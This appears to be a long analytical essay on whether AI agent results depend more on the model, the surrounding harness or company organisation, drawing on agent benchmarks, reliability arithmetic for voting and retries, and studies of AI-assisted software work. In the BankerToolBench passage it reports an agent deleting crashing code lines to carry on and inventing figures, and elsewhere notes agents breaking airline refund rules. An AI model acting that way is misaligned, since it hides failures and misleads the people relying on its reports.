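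### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent effect of a harness, the software around a model, on a leading model's score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system must work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation treats the Standard score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies.

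The gap of 37.2 points is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs, and it limits what we can conclude from *Harness-Bench*. A very capable model may vary little between harnesses on office work and still benefit a lot from better context management on other tasks. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because Astra had already reached 62.7 percent without OpenAI's features. The two scores also come from a single model, so they can't show how much a weaker model would gain from the same adapter.

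### Why the results differ

The table below splits the published scores in the same way for each grid. Only Wang and colleagues report reruns separately, so in the other rows chance differences between runs are mixed into the other parts of the split, mostly the interaction.

| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 3 similar models, harnesses from minimal to full | 3% | 88% | 9% | not separate |
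| Liu and Han: 7 unequal models, 3 popular harnesses, 45 hard tasks | 96% | under 1% | 4% | not separate |
| *When Agents Fail*: 4 models, 4 harnesses, the same 45 tasks | 34% | 34% | 32% | not separate |
| *Harness-Bench*: 10 models, 7 harnesses, general tasks | 51% | 11% | 38% | not separate |
| *MedicalHarness*: 5 models, 5 harnesses, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each study tested. In Liu and Han's results for the 45 hard tasks, the average variance between harnesses is about 12, not far below the 18.5 that Zhang and colleagues found, although chance probably accounts for much of the 12. The variance between models is about 269, compared with 2.4 in Zhang and colleagues' results. Two of Liu and Han's models, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had exactly the same average over the three harnesses. If Liu and Han had tested only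 those two, the model's share of the variance would have been zero.

The medical results also depend on which models are compared. On questions about long patient histories, harnesses caused more variance than models among the three models that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results. When they included their other two models, with the same harnesses and tasks, models caused more variance than harnesses.

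The choice of harnesses also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared a bare harness with a good one, while Liu and Han compared finished products that many people had already tested and improved. A harness can perform well with few features, since mini-SWE-agent has very few and kept up with Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness also had long tool descriptions and a limit of 50 steps, which may have hurt it more than the missing features did, though nobody has tested this directly.

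A single model can also change the shares a great deal. If we remove Qwen3.8-27B from *Harness-Bench*, the interaction's share falls from 38 percent to about 17, and the model's share rises from 51 to about 71. Most models did reasonably well in most harnesses, but Qwen3.8-27B did terribly in two, so the 38 percent figure doesn't mean that every model needs its own harness.

Some published comparisons make the harness and the model look closer in importance than they are. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, another set of coding tasks, the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. But Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. Some of the difference between harnesses may therefore reflect how carefully people connected them to the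 benchmark. This still matters to an airline, because even a good harness won't work well if it is poorly connected to the booking system.

Ranges can also overstate the model's importance. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tested agents on long professional tasks that industry experts had contributed from their own work. Liu and Han report that scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. The second range is more than three times the first, but twelve scores usually have a wider range than five, even if the underlying variation is equal. If scores follow a bell curve, correcting for this reduces the ratio to about 2.5. Most of the results also come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the 4.9 points.

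### What the comparisons imply for the next dollar

A company with a bare harness should probably improve it before paying for a slightly better model. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the full harness added at least 8.5 points to every model, while switching between models added at most 5.0. Not every later round of work will add as much, because the first few fixes may deal with lost context and failed tools, and the next few with problems that rarely happen.

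Liu and Han's results suggest that if the company already has a competent harness, its agent won't solve many more tasks on average with a different one. It could solve far more if the company replaced a weak model with a strong one. The company might still switch harnesses to save money, for example if another costs a third as much and has about the same success rate. It should first rerun its current agent to see how much the results vary between runs, so that it knows how large a difference to ignore.

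The failed pairings are a good reason to spend a small amount on testing before launch, because discovering that a model keeps calling a missing tool takes much less work than building a new harness or training a new model. Further spending on matching models to harnesses may not achieve much. In *Harness-Bench*, choosing a separate harness for each model, rather than one for all of them, raised the share of fully completed tasks by only 2.5 to 2.7 points on tasks not used to make the choice, and hardly changed the average score.

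In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 95 cents per general task in the Nanobot harness and completed 24.8 percent of the tasks in full. In the OpenClaw harness it cost 32 cents per task and completed 31.0 percent, so a company using Nanobot could have saved money and got better results by changing the harness. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, cost about 1 cent per task in OpenClaw and completed 26.3 percent, which is at least as good as Sol's result in Nanobot for about a ninetieth of the price.

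If the company uses OpenClaw, Sol costs about $31 more than Luna per 100 tasks and completes 4.7 more of them, or roughly $6.50 for each additional completed task. Sol is worth the extra money if a completed task saves the company $20 of somebody's time, but not if it saves $2. Each figure comes from a single run, so a company would need reruns before relying on a gap of 4.7 points. Still, this is the right kind of calculation because it compares what the next improvement adds with what it costs, which a share of variance can't do.

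The choice between today's products may make little practical difference on the hardest work. In the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, the usual combinations of model and harness passed fewer than 1 percent of tasks on average, and the best combination Sun and colleagues tested passed fewer than 10 percent. Those results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. They show that neither the models nor the general harnesses of the time were good enough for these tasks, but they don't show which would have been cheaper to improve.

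The grids also leave out most deployment engineering. Every agent had the files and tools it needed, so the grids don't measure the value of integration, access controls or ways to reverse mistakes. The airline needs some of this work whichever harness it chooses, and some of it protects customers without increasing how many tasks the agent completes. A small harness effect therefore doesn't mean that deployment engineering has a low return.

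None of the studies measures the return on alignment research either. Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B come from different companies and differ in far more than alignment, including their training data and the computing power used to build them. We can't tell how many of the 25 additional tasks Opus solves are due to alignment research, in either the narrow or the wide sense. The gap supports spending on better models, but a developer might improve a model more cheaply with better data or more computation than with alignment research.

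Most of these benchmarks also mainly reward completed tasks and give little weight to how the agent behaved along the way. *Harness-Bench* is a partial exception, because it gives an agent zero for a task if the agent discloses sensitive data or takes a prohibited action. But a model that refuses an improper refund can still get the same score as one that never receives such a request. Alignment research that made an agent more honest about its mistakes could be very valuable to an airline without changing the agent's scores.

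A developer could measure the return with a different grid. The developer would give copies of one model different amounts of a particular kind of alignment training, then run each copy in harnesses that had received different amounts of engineering. They would record the cost of both kinds of work and count unauthorised actions and false reports as well as completed tasks. The InstructGPT experiment came fairly close, since it compared extra training with a better prompt, but it didn't involve agents. Until somebody runs this kind of experiment with current agents, there is no direct experimental support for the claim that the next dollar should move from alignment to harnesses, or the other way.

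## How reliable a model must be before engineering can help

People who put the model first often say that useful engineering requires a good model. Nobody has tested this directly, but simple probability shows how good a model must be before particular kinds of engineering can help. The threshold depends on how long the task is, how often the model repeats the same mistake, and how well the software recognises a wrong answer.

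### Errors over a long task

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the model completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. On a task of 100 steps, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right succeeds 37 percent of the time, and one that gets 99.9 percent right succeeds 90 percent of the time. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

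A company could get this improvement by waiting for a model that makes a tenth as many errors, or by building a harness that catches and repairs nine errors out of ten. The formula gives the same result for both.

Real tasks often break the formula's assumptions. An agent that notices a failed tool call can try again, so pⁿ may underestimate its chance of success. But an agent that opens the wrong passenger's booking may carry out every later step correctly on that record, and a harness that checked those steps one at a time would find no errors.

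### Voting

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can reduce errors. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an airline's policy permits a refund, if each of three independent answers is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Voting therefore raises accuracy from 90 percent to 97.2 percent, but lowers it from 40 percent to 35.2 percent.

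On a question with two possible answers, majority voting makes a model more accurate if it is right more than half the time. Below that threshold, voting makes it less accurate, and more votes make either effect larger. With 101 votes, a model that is right 60 percent of the time reaches about 98 percent, while one that is right 40 percent of the time falls to about 2 percent. If a question has many possible answers, the threshold can be lower, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

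Voting works much less well when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time overall, but in 4 percent of cases, perhaps those involving insurance that the passenger bought after booking, it misreads the policy on every attempt. The majority of three is then right about 95 percent of the time, not 97.2, and adding more votes cannot raise this above 96. The airline would do better to write the insurance rule into its gate.

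The airline also has to hold the vote on what the copies of the agent propose, before any of them acts. If three copies each paid a refund, the customer would get three refunds.

### Checking and retrying

A harness can also check each answer and have the model try again if the answer fails. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then p/(p + (1 − p)f), and the model needs 1/(p + (1 − p)f) attempts on average to get an answer accepted.

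If a checker accepts one in ten wrong answers, a model that is right half the time needs an average of 1.8 attempts to produce an accepted answer, and 91 percent of its accepted answers are right. A model that is right 5 percent of the time needs 6.9 attempts, and only 34 percent of its accepted answers are right. For 99 percent of accepted answers to be right, the checker can accept about 1 in 99 wrong answers from the better model, but only about 1 in 1,900 from the weaker one.

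There is no sharp threshold of reliability above which engineering starts to help. If the checker never makes a mistake, even the weaker model eventually succeeds, after 20 attempts on average. A program that verifies formal mathematical proofs is nearly that reliable, but most checkers are not. The airline's gate, for example, can't catch a refund on the wrong booking if that booking is also refundable. A person could check for this, but if checking takes her as long as handling the request, the agent saves no time.

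A weak model may also produce wrong answers that are harder to catch. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied two sets of short programming problems whose automatic tests checked only part of what the code had to do. Models that were less accurate on a single try also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no amount of retrying lets a weak enough model match a single try by a strong enough one.

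They also found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, because wrong answers that pass the check do harm. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy tasks, which it gets right 80 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 1 percent of the time, with the same checker as before. The first attempt adds about 81 right answers and 12 wrong ones that pass the check. The third adds about 3 right answers and 8 wrong ones, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks are hard. If a wrong refund costs as much as a right one saves, the airline should stop after two attempts and send the remaining tasks to its staff.

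Thompson's experiment with small coding models fits this pattern, since his checks produced their large gains among models that could already follow instructions.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest demonstration of what engineering can do. Most of the team worked at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, a technology services company. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway point. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

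Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. Each call included the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the model had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and both went into the next call.

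The harness collected answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often came from muddled reasoning. If only one wrong answer is competing, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where p is the chance that each vote is right.

The team used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got about 0.22 percent of moves wrong in an initial sample. At that rate, the model would make about 2,300 errors in a million moves without voting. By the formula, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.6 percent when the required lead is two votes and 99 percent when it is three. The team required three, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

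Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues projected what each of several models would cost for a 95 percent chance of success. The table shows six of these projections.

| Model | Moves wrong | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
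| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | not possible |

The average number of votes per move is roughly k/(2p − 1), which grows without limit as p falls towards one half. Gpt-4.1-nano needed about 100 votes per move and gpt-4.1-mini about three, so gpt-4.1-nano would have cost 12 times as much overall, even at a quarter of the price per token. Llama 3.2 3B got every sampled move wrong, so voting could not help it. Above the threshold, the reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than gpt-4.1-mini but would have cost nearly three times as much.

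The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the procedure is known and was in every prompt, each move has exactly one right answer, and everything the model needs to know fits into a few lines. A short program could solve it without a model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out long procedures, not whether they can devise them. But a company that knows a procedure this precisely would usually do better to write ordinary code.

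Separating the steps was also essential. If a model gets 99 percent of moves right, then by the team's formula, asking for 100 moves in each call would roughly double the cost, and asking for 500 would multiply it by more than 100. Long answers rarely match exactly, so the votes split among many different answers. Votes on three drafts of a letter to a passenger would split too, because all three could be good without any two being identical.

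Errors were not fully independent even in this puzzle. One move took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. In the wrong answers the team published for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task.

They also tried a version in which the model breaks up the problem itself. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones. This is a step towards tasks without a ready-made procedure, but multiplication still has one right answer. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the original system as executing a known plan, and names creative reasoning as the next step. The experiment is strong evidence that a harness can make a fairly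 reliable model extremely reliable on steps that people have already defined, but it doesn't show that a harness can work out the steps.

### Whether reliability keeps pace with capability

If models quickly became reliable enough on their own, this engineering would soon be unnecessary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, simulated tool failures and changed the format of the data.

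Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Reliability, which the team measured separately, improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Consistency was particularly weak, with low scores for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team scored consistency on each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five gets 0.04.

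Low consistency partly helps engineers, however, because voting and retrying work best on errors that come and go. For example, two agents might each get 60 percent of yes-or-no questions right. If one has a 60 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each try, enough votes will bring its accuracy close to 100 percent. Voting won't improve the other if it always fails on the same 40 percent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the second agent has a different advantage, since a company that can identify its recurring failures can fix them or add safeguards.

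The company can send likely failures to its staff only if it can identify them, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, and they broke the airline's rules much less often. Charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would worry an airline, was still the most common violation.

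Rabanser and colleagues think this uneven progress suggests that developers deliberately trained for accurate confidence and safer behaviour. If they are right, post-training has improved some kinds of reliability that greater capability alone did not. That would support spending on alignment in the broad sense, but they inferred this explanation from the pattern of results and did not test it. They also used only one harness for each set of tasks, so their results don't show how much a better harness would have helped.

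They answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right is consistent, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures reliability by the length of task an agent can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks and reports the task length, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to 50 or 80 percent. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) models the chance of completing a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 percent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

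The 80 percent horizon is therefore h divided by 4^(1/β). If h is eight hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of two hours. If β is 0.6, that length falls to about 48 minutes. These values of β are only illustrations, but they show why an airline can learn little from a headline figure of eight hours about which tasks it could hand over without supervision.

If β stays the same as models improve, the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons grow at the same rate. Published estimates don't settle whether they have. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon. Because the estimates come from different dates, and METR corrected a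 curve-fitting mistake between them, they don't establish that the 80 percent horizon is growing more slowly, as it appears to be.

People also become less reliable on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay based on METR's data, measures the longest tasks on which a model still succeeds more often than the people who tried them. By this standard, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. An airline choosing between an agent and its own staff should compare their error rates in this way. But METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of its horizons, says that its human testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the essay probably understates how reliable people are.

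METR also warns in that note that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98 percent to be worth automating, especially where errors are serious and hard to detect. An agent breaks even at 98 percent if an undetected error costs 49 times what a success saves, for example if a correct refund saves the airline $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $245. If a cheap checker stops nine out of ten wrong refunds and passes them to staff, who handle them at the usual cost, the agent breaks even at 83 percent. If someone can build that checker, the airline can start using the agent much earlier.

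### Where error correction adds the most

The next table shows the chance of completing a task of 100 yes-or-no steps if errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the task.

| Steps the model gets right | No correction | Harness repairs nine errors in ten | Majority of three votes on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 90% | under 0.01% | 37% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% | 48% |
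| 98% | 13% | 82% | 89% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that gets half the steps right is almost useless even with a harness that repairs nine errors in ten. When the model gets 98 percent of steps right, the same harness adds 69 points and voting adds 76. At 99.99 percent, neither adds more than about one point because so few errors are left to correct. A model at the bottom of the table therefore has to improve before engineering can help, but the need for a better model is a poor reason to keep putting off engineering once the model reaches the middle.

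The middle range of reliability depends on the length of the task. The model in the million-step experiment got 99.78 percent of moves right, so voting would add fairly little on a task of 100 steps. Over a million steps, voting raised its chance of success from practically zero to 99 percent. As a rough guide, error correction helps most when the model would otherwise make a few errors per task. An airline's error-correcting code will therefore lose its value if better models keep handling the same simple refunds, but not if they take on longer jobs, such as rebooking a whole tour group after a cancelled flight.

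The threshold applies only to engineering meant to correct wrong answers. A daily cap on refunds limits the losses from even a very unreliable agent, though it doesn't make the agent useful.

A company can get a rough idea of whether engineering would help by running its agent several times on a sample of its own tasks. If the agent fails at most steps, buying a better model will probably help most. If it usually succeeds but makes different mistakes each time, votes and retries should help. Mistakes that recur in every run require a new rule in the gate, better instructions or more training on that kind of case.

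## Why companies get less from AI than the models seem to offer

An AI agent that handles refunds well in a test may still earn an airline nothing, perhaps because nobody has connected it to the payment system or because every refund still waits for the same two supervisors to approve it. Cases like these are the most natural evidence for the claim that deployment engineering is the bottleneck. But a company can also get too little from AI because the model isn't good enough, or because of how the company works. It may have too few people to check the results, a department that won't share its data, or managers with no reason to change anything.

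### More agents, but no more firms with profits to show

The consultancy McKinsey surveys companies about AI every year. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said theirs was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet only 37 percent of all respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39 percent in the previous edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The 40 percent covers only large organisations and the 37 percent covers all sizes, so we can't treat the gap between them as the share of failed deployments.

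The survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026, and 1,719 people in 97 countries answered. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. Each answer is one employee's belief about his or her employer, and nobody checked the answers against company accounts. With samples of this size, the two-point fall could easily be chance, and the survey could also have missed a small rise.

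A flat share doesn't prove that AI's benefits stayed flat. If companies that already profited from AI began to profit more, the 37 percent wouldn't change. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and called its value significant was also unchanged, at about 6 percent. Competition could also hide some benefits. If every airline cut the cost of refunds and lowered its fares to match, passengers would gain and profits would stay the same.

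McKinsey attributes the shortfall to how companies organise work. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6 percent said they had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. One of the report's authors concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". McKinsey sells advice on organisational change, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The successful group also contains only 92 people, and the cause may run the other way, since a company already making money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it.

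Models improved a great deal between the two surveys, so better models were evidently not enough to make AI profitable for more companies within a year. The survey gives much less evidence about whether engineering or organisation was holding companies back. At an airline, redesigning the refund process could mean writing new software or letting junior staff approve payments.

### From written code to released software

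Software development offers better evidence because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. They save changes in bundles called commits, submit a pull request so colleagues can review the changes before they become part of the product, and later release a new version to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used these records to study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The table shows their estimates of how much activity rose among developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

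| Stage | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180 percent rise in commits therefore became a 30 percent rise in releases. To get these estimates, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. They avoided comparing people in the same year because many supposed non-users may have been using AI privately. When they applied the method to two coding tools that don't involve AI, they found very small effects, which makes it less likely that the estimates merely reflect busy periods.

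The study covers public code, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. The estimate for releases also depends on far fewer people than the one for commits. Among adopters of GitHub's own autonomous agent, 57,377 developers counted towards the commit estimate but only 7,335 towards the release estimate, which required a previous release. Some of the apparent loss between stages may come from padded code at the first stage, since seventeen times as many lines surely represents less than seventeen times as much useful work.

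Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while people put the same effort into the next. With the degree of substitution between AI and human effort that they estimate, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output would rise if the earlier stage's output rose by 1 percent. If θ is 0.5, which is only an illustration, multiplying the earlier stage by 2.8 raises the next by 24 percent. Multiplying it by a million raises the next by 26 percent. An AI tool that writes code even faster would add almost nothing, because people's time to review and assemble it has nearly run out.

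In the same theory, better models help if they make fewer mistakes, because each hour of human review can then approve more AI output. Automatic tests could have the same effect, and a company could also hire more reviewers. All three would relieve the bottleneck, but the study doesn't show which is cheapest.

None of them would necessarily bring in customers. Demirer and colleagues also examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps weren't very good, or people hadn't found them.

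### A queue at code review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the records but took no part in the analysis.

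The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Not all of this increase was due to AI, and the developers had chosen when to start using it. The researchers' main estimate is a gain of 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after adoption and adjusts for changes that affected everyone. Stricter methods gave smaller average gains, one of which wasn't statistically significant.

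The additional work piled up at code review. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became thinner, with the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented falling from about 39 to 21 percent.

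These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. The number with written human comments still rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

The bottleneck was originally organisational, because the company added code faster than it added reviewers. It responded mainly with deployment engineering, introducing automated review and, later, automatic approval of some changes. This kept the work moving, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But He and colleagues warn that measures like the reversal rate miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain, so the company may only have postponed the problem.

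It is impossible to tell from these data whether a better model would have helped. Three new Anthropic models came out during the study, and the researchers tried to separate their effects from the general growth in AI use. As a check, they also tested for the effect of a made-up model release in August 2025. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The age of the code mattered as well. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. A better model might work better on old code, or engineers might clean up the code first.

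This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic management, so other companies would probably gain less. There is some sign of the same strain in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for who had contributed the code, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

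### What a list of failures can show

These studies concern people who use AI. When agents work without human help, researchers can read the record of each attempt and try to explain why it failed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a common early reference on systems in which several agents divide a task. Experts read 150 records and agreed on 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then used their categories to label 1,642 records from seven systems.

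The labels mostly describe what went wrong, which can leave the cause unclear. One label, for example, is for repeating a completed step. An agent may do this because the model reasons badly or because the harness dropped the part of the conversation containing that step. To find out which, someone has to change either the model or the harness and run the task again.

Cemri and colleagues changed how the agents in one system worked together while keeping the same model, and its success rate rose by 9.4 percent. This shows that the design was causing some failures, but most remained, and the researchers concluded that isolated fixes are not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that better models "will be insufficient" to deal with every kind of failure, because even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organisation. That is a reasonable prediction, but they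 made it about models that are now far out of date.

A different design can also replace old failures with new ones. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that belong to different people and keep their information private, as when a passenger's agent argues with the airline's. Some of the earlier failures, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own record, but new ones arise only because the agents have different owners.

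*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 480 office tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. The researchers work for Mercor, which runs a marketplace for such experts. Most of the tasks would take a professional an hour or two. In January 2026, the best model completed 24.0 percent of the tasks on a single try, though today's models would probably do much better. The agents had every file they needed and no colleagues to wait for, so organisational obstacles can't explain the failures.

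The failures could still come from the model or the harness. All eight models used the same harness, and the researchers' breakdown of failures shows how each attempt ended but not why. GPT-5.2, for example, passed 23.0 percent of its attempts, got partial credit on 33.5 percent, scored zero on 40.8 percent, and hit the 250-step limit on the remaining 2.7 percent. Vidgen and colleagues attribute the step-limit failures to poor reasoning, poor planning and harness overheads, but they did not fix the harness and rerun the test.

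The repeated runs show that retrying could fix only some of the failures. GPT-5.2 completed 40.0 percent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, so a harness that made eight attempts and always recognised a correct answer would have raised its score from 23 to 40 percent. Completing the other 60 percent would have required a better model, a different harness, or more attempts, although by the eighth attempt, each additional attempt was adding less than a percentage point.

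*BankerToolBench* (2026) comes closer to identifying causes, though for only one agent. On its investment-banking tasks, 41 percent of the agent's failures involved faulty code or spreadsheet formulas, 27 percent bad reasoning, 18 percent giving up on finding data, and 13 percent made-up figures. When its code crashed, the agent sometimes deleted the line that failed and carried on. Fixing the bad reasoning mainly requires a better model. A developer could address made-up figures either by training the model to admit that data is missing, which is alignment research, or by writing a check that traces every number to a source document.

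Other failures are easier to fix. In *AlphaEval* (2026), which uses tasks from companies' real work, some agents wrote sensible analyses in a format that the next program could not use. A company could fix that with a template or a few lines of conversion code, without waiting for a better model. But in the same tests, agents that got a company's industry wrong then got its market size and competitors wrong too, which a template would not have fixed.

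### Spending has grown anyway

Companies are spending more on AI, which we might not expect if deployment were as badly stuck as the profit figures suggest. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. In McKinsey's survey, 60 percent of respondents expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year. The AI companies' revenues have risen sharply as a result, and Anthropic already has thousands of large customers.

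This growth partly supports the view that the model matters most. Companies bought far more AI as models improved, often without redesigning much. Final output rose too. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 percent. But the newer tools had better harnesses as well as better models, so better models can't explain the whole increase.

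Revenue is also a poor measure of what customers gain, because it reflects only what they pay. At He's company, spending per developer rose about twentyfold while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7, so each pull request cost about twelve times as much in AI fees. The company may still have come out ahead, since engineers' time is expensive. But Anthropic's revenue can grow rapidly without its customers' profits growing, at least until those customers decide the money is wasted.

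### The firms that deploy and the firms that build

The evidence from software is good enough to conclude that many companies would gain from spending more on handling a model's output, including reviewers, automatic tests and connections to other systems. Some of this work is more management than engineering. For example, an airline with a competent AI refund agent but a long approval queue should shorten the queue before improving the agent.

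The queues aren't a reason to take money from alignment research, because the companies that have them are mostly customers of the AI companies that fund this research. AI companies employ some engineers to help customers, but they could hire more by spending less on almost anything.

Customers do pay for alignment indirectly, through the price of the model. If 5 percent of the $856 a month that He's company spent on each developer went to alignment research, which is only a guess, that would be about $43. If Anthropic cut all of that research and passed on the whole saving, the company could pay a reviewer, at $90 an hour, for about another half hour per developer each month.

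Cutting alignment research could even lengthen the review queue. Review takes time because people can't assume that an agent did what it was asked and described its work accurately. If they had good reason to trust its reports, they could check the risky changes closely and let the rest through. Nobody has measured how much time this would save, but in Demirer and colleagues' theory, more trustworthy reporting is one of the few model improvements that would still matter once code is nearly free.

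The critics' argument works better for a company that both builds models and uses them heavily in its own work. If its engineers can't review code as fast as its agents write it, the company could move people from alignment research to building better review tools. But how to help people check work they don't have time to read in full is one of the oldest problems in alignment research, so some of its alignment researchers may already be working on it.

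## Whether recent safety failures came from the model or from the system around it

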